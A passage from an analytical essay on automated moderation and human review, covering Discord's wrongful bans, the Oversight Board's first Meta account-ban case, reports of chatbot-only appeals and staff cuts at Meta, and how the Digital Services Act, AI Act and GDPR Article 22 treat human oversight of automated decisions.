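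Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) doubts that a reviewer would have decided that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. According to Discord, no reviewer did, because the software imposed the ban before anyone had looked. Discord also says that staff always review flagged content "before any action is taken", but even when the software works as intended, it pauses uploads before that review, and a pause is already an action.

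Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, attributed about 200 of the bans to grid-like images, all over one weekend, and about 8,000 since May to other harmless images. The company's support account put the larger group at around 8,200. Some reports, however, blame grids for all the bans.

That weekend was probably not unusually bad. Even if the bug appeared on 1 May, the 8,200 bans before the weekend averaged more than 120 a day, compared with about 100 a day over the weekend. The grids may have attracted attention because users could recognise a pattern and compare their cases. People whom Discord had banned over unrelated pictures had no easy way to learn that thousands of others had the same problem.

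Discord says it has now unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central reports that users disputed this in a note they added to the company's post on X.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

In June 2026 the Oversight Board reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta disabled in 2025. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a woman journalist. The Board upheld the ban because of these threats, but it had serious concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts.

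Meta's review process had failed the journalist first. She got the threats reviewed only by complaining to Meta employees she knew, and even then it took two attempts. After the first, Meta removed a post that insulted her but left the threats up. The Board notes that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

The Board thinks the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking content rules, so the next penalty was permanent. The Board suggests making an account read-only for a set period. This would also reduce the harm from mistakes, since wrongly losing the ability to post for a week is much less serious than permanently losing an account.

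The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely complaints from users about their own bans. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal. People with a grievance are also much more likely to write in, so the comments cannot show how often Meta wrongly bans accounts.

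Even a very low error rate would affect many people. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts every year, many for entirely legitimate reasons. For every billion accounts disabled, an error rate of 0.1% would mean a million wrongful bans.

The decision sets out principles for Meta and other platforms. Platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played in enforcing it, and users should keep access to this information after losing the account. Users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal. Platforms should prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban, and should publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules.

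The Board argues that an appeal is ineffective if it sends the same inputs through the same automated process. Evidence from security triage supports this, as GPT-4.1 introduced far more errors than it corrected when it reviewed its own verdicts. But the Board does not object to all use of AI in appeals. A user's explanation that a stranger had taken over the account is new evidence, and a model could use it to reach a different answer.

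Deciding which cases are borderline is harder. If the model that made the decision also selects which appeals go to a person, no person will ever review the mistakes it made with high confidence. A platform could avoid this by sending every appeal against a permanent ban to a person, or by using a separate system to select appeals for human review. SMEX (2026) also wants Meta to bar human reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, as the Board recommended in an earlier case.

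Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* reported afterwards that Meta had not yet formally responded. On 2 December 2026 the Oversight Board announced a second account case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The case concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name.

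### Who decides appeals at Meta

Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but some users' complaints are hard to reconcile with this. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post based on Canadian news reports, describes the case of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. She says that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal, told her she could not appeal again and never explained which rule her Facebook account had broken. She could reach only chatbots. Two women who spoke to WMAR-2 News regained their Instagram accounts after the station contacted Meta.

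Meta's statement and these complaints could both be true. The "final decision" might come at a stage that many users never reach. A person can also reject an appeal in three minutes, so a quick rejection does not prove that a machine made the decision, although three minutes is very little time to assess a 20-year-old account. Meta could clear this up by publishing the share of appeals that a person decides, how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reverse the ban.

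Outside records are too limited to answer the question. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored documented a response to 98 of the 296 appeals reported among the incidents it collected in the first half of 2026. It is not known whether people wrote those responses, and some users may have received an answer without telling the organisation. Infobae also says that 514 of the organisation's 657 incidents were on Meta's platforms, so the Guardian's figure of 657 for Meta may be the total for all platforms.

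Meta employees say there are fewer people at the company to turn to than before. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's November report, in which one employee describes "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to Harrison Dupré, one insider repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem, only to find that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help. If these accounts are right, the journalist in the Oversight Board's case might find it harder to get the threats reviewed today.

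Because Meta is also moving some of the work to AI, staff cuts leave reviewers less time for each case only if staff shrinks faster than the workload. For example, if a team loses two-thirds of its staff and half its queue, each reviewer has 50% more cases. The remaining cases are probably harder too, since a company would normally automate the easy ones first. Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people and that users can appeal, but neither point shows how many people are left to hear the appeals.

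### What European law requires

Three European Union laws deal with human review. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, the AI Act's oversight rules cover a list of "high-risk" uses, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers certain automated decisions about people.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act's high-risk rules | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Reasons, appeals and error reporting | Generally not covered | Possibly, for automated bans with serious effects |
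| Security triage | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Rarely |
| Risk prediction | Not covered | Covers listed uses, such as credit scoring | Covers fully automated decisions with serious effects |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an effective appeal. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and say whether it used automation. SMEX points out that the platform must also explain how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely on automation alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the law covers some cases where moderation missed a violation. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision does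 not bind the platform.

However, "under the supervision" of staff could mean that a person reads every complaint or that a person oversees software that answers thousands. The law sets no minimum time per case. It also allows a platform to make the first decision automatically, so a wrongly banned shopkeeper may lose several days' trade before a person reviews the ban. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules, and the law does not protect users outside the EU, such as Ault.

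Article 15 requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, how many complaints they receive, and how often they reverse decisions. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by the EU's official languages, which would help show whether errors fall unevenly. But those languages do not include Arabic or Amharic, and the law does not prescribe a single way to measure error. In the earlier example, a platform would report an error rate of 2.4% if it counted only successful appeals, but about 10% if it checked a random sample.

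Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them, but it does not entitle them to a reversal.

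These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The first date would apply to a credit-scoring model, and the second probably to a sepsis predictor sold as part of a medical device.

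The list of high-risk uses includes some assessments of whether a person will reoffend, but a tool as simple as RisCanvi may not count as AI under the Act. Ordinary moderation and most security triage are not on the list, although a system that scores employees as possible insider threats might qualify because the list covers software that monitors workers' behaviour. Even where the Act applies, it does not specify how many cases one person may oversee.

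Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

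An automatic refusal of credit is a clear example. Permanently closing the account of somebody who earns a living through it may be another, but locking an employee out for ten minutes after a strange login almost certainly is not. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for prisons and police, but the tools that HMPPS uses in England and Wales fall under British law.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, not to those in which a person takes a real part. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that this person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so an institution cannot avoid the rule by having an employee routinely sign off. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the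 score.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states discussed a later draft that dropped this change. The proposal is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's deadlines, and Article 22's existing wording applies unless the EU adopts a new one.

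None of these laws gives anyone a right to have a closed security alert reviewed. Customers whose data an intruder steals will seldom know that a model dismissed the warning, so the company has to arrange the review itself, for example by having analysts check a random sample of closed alerts.
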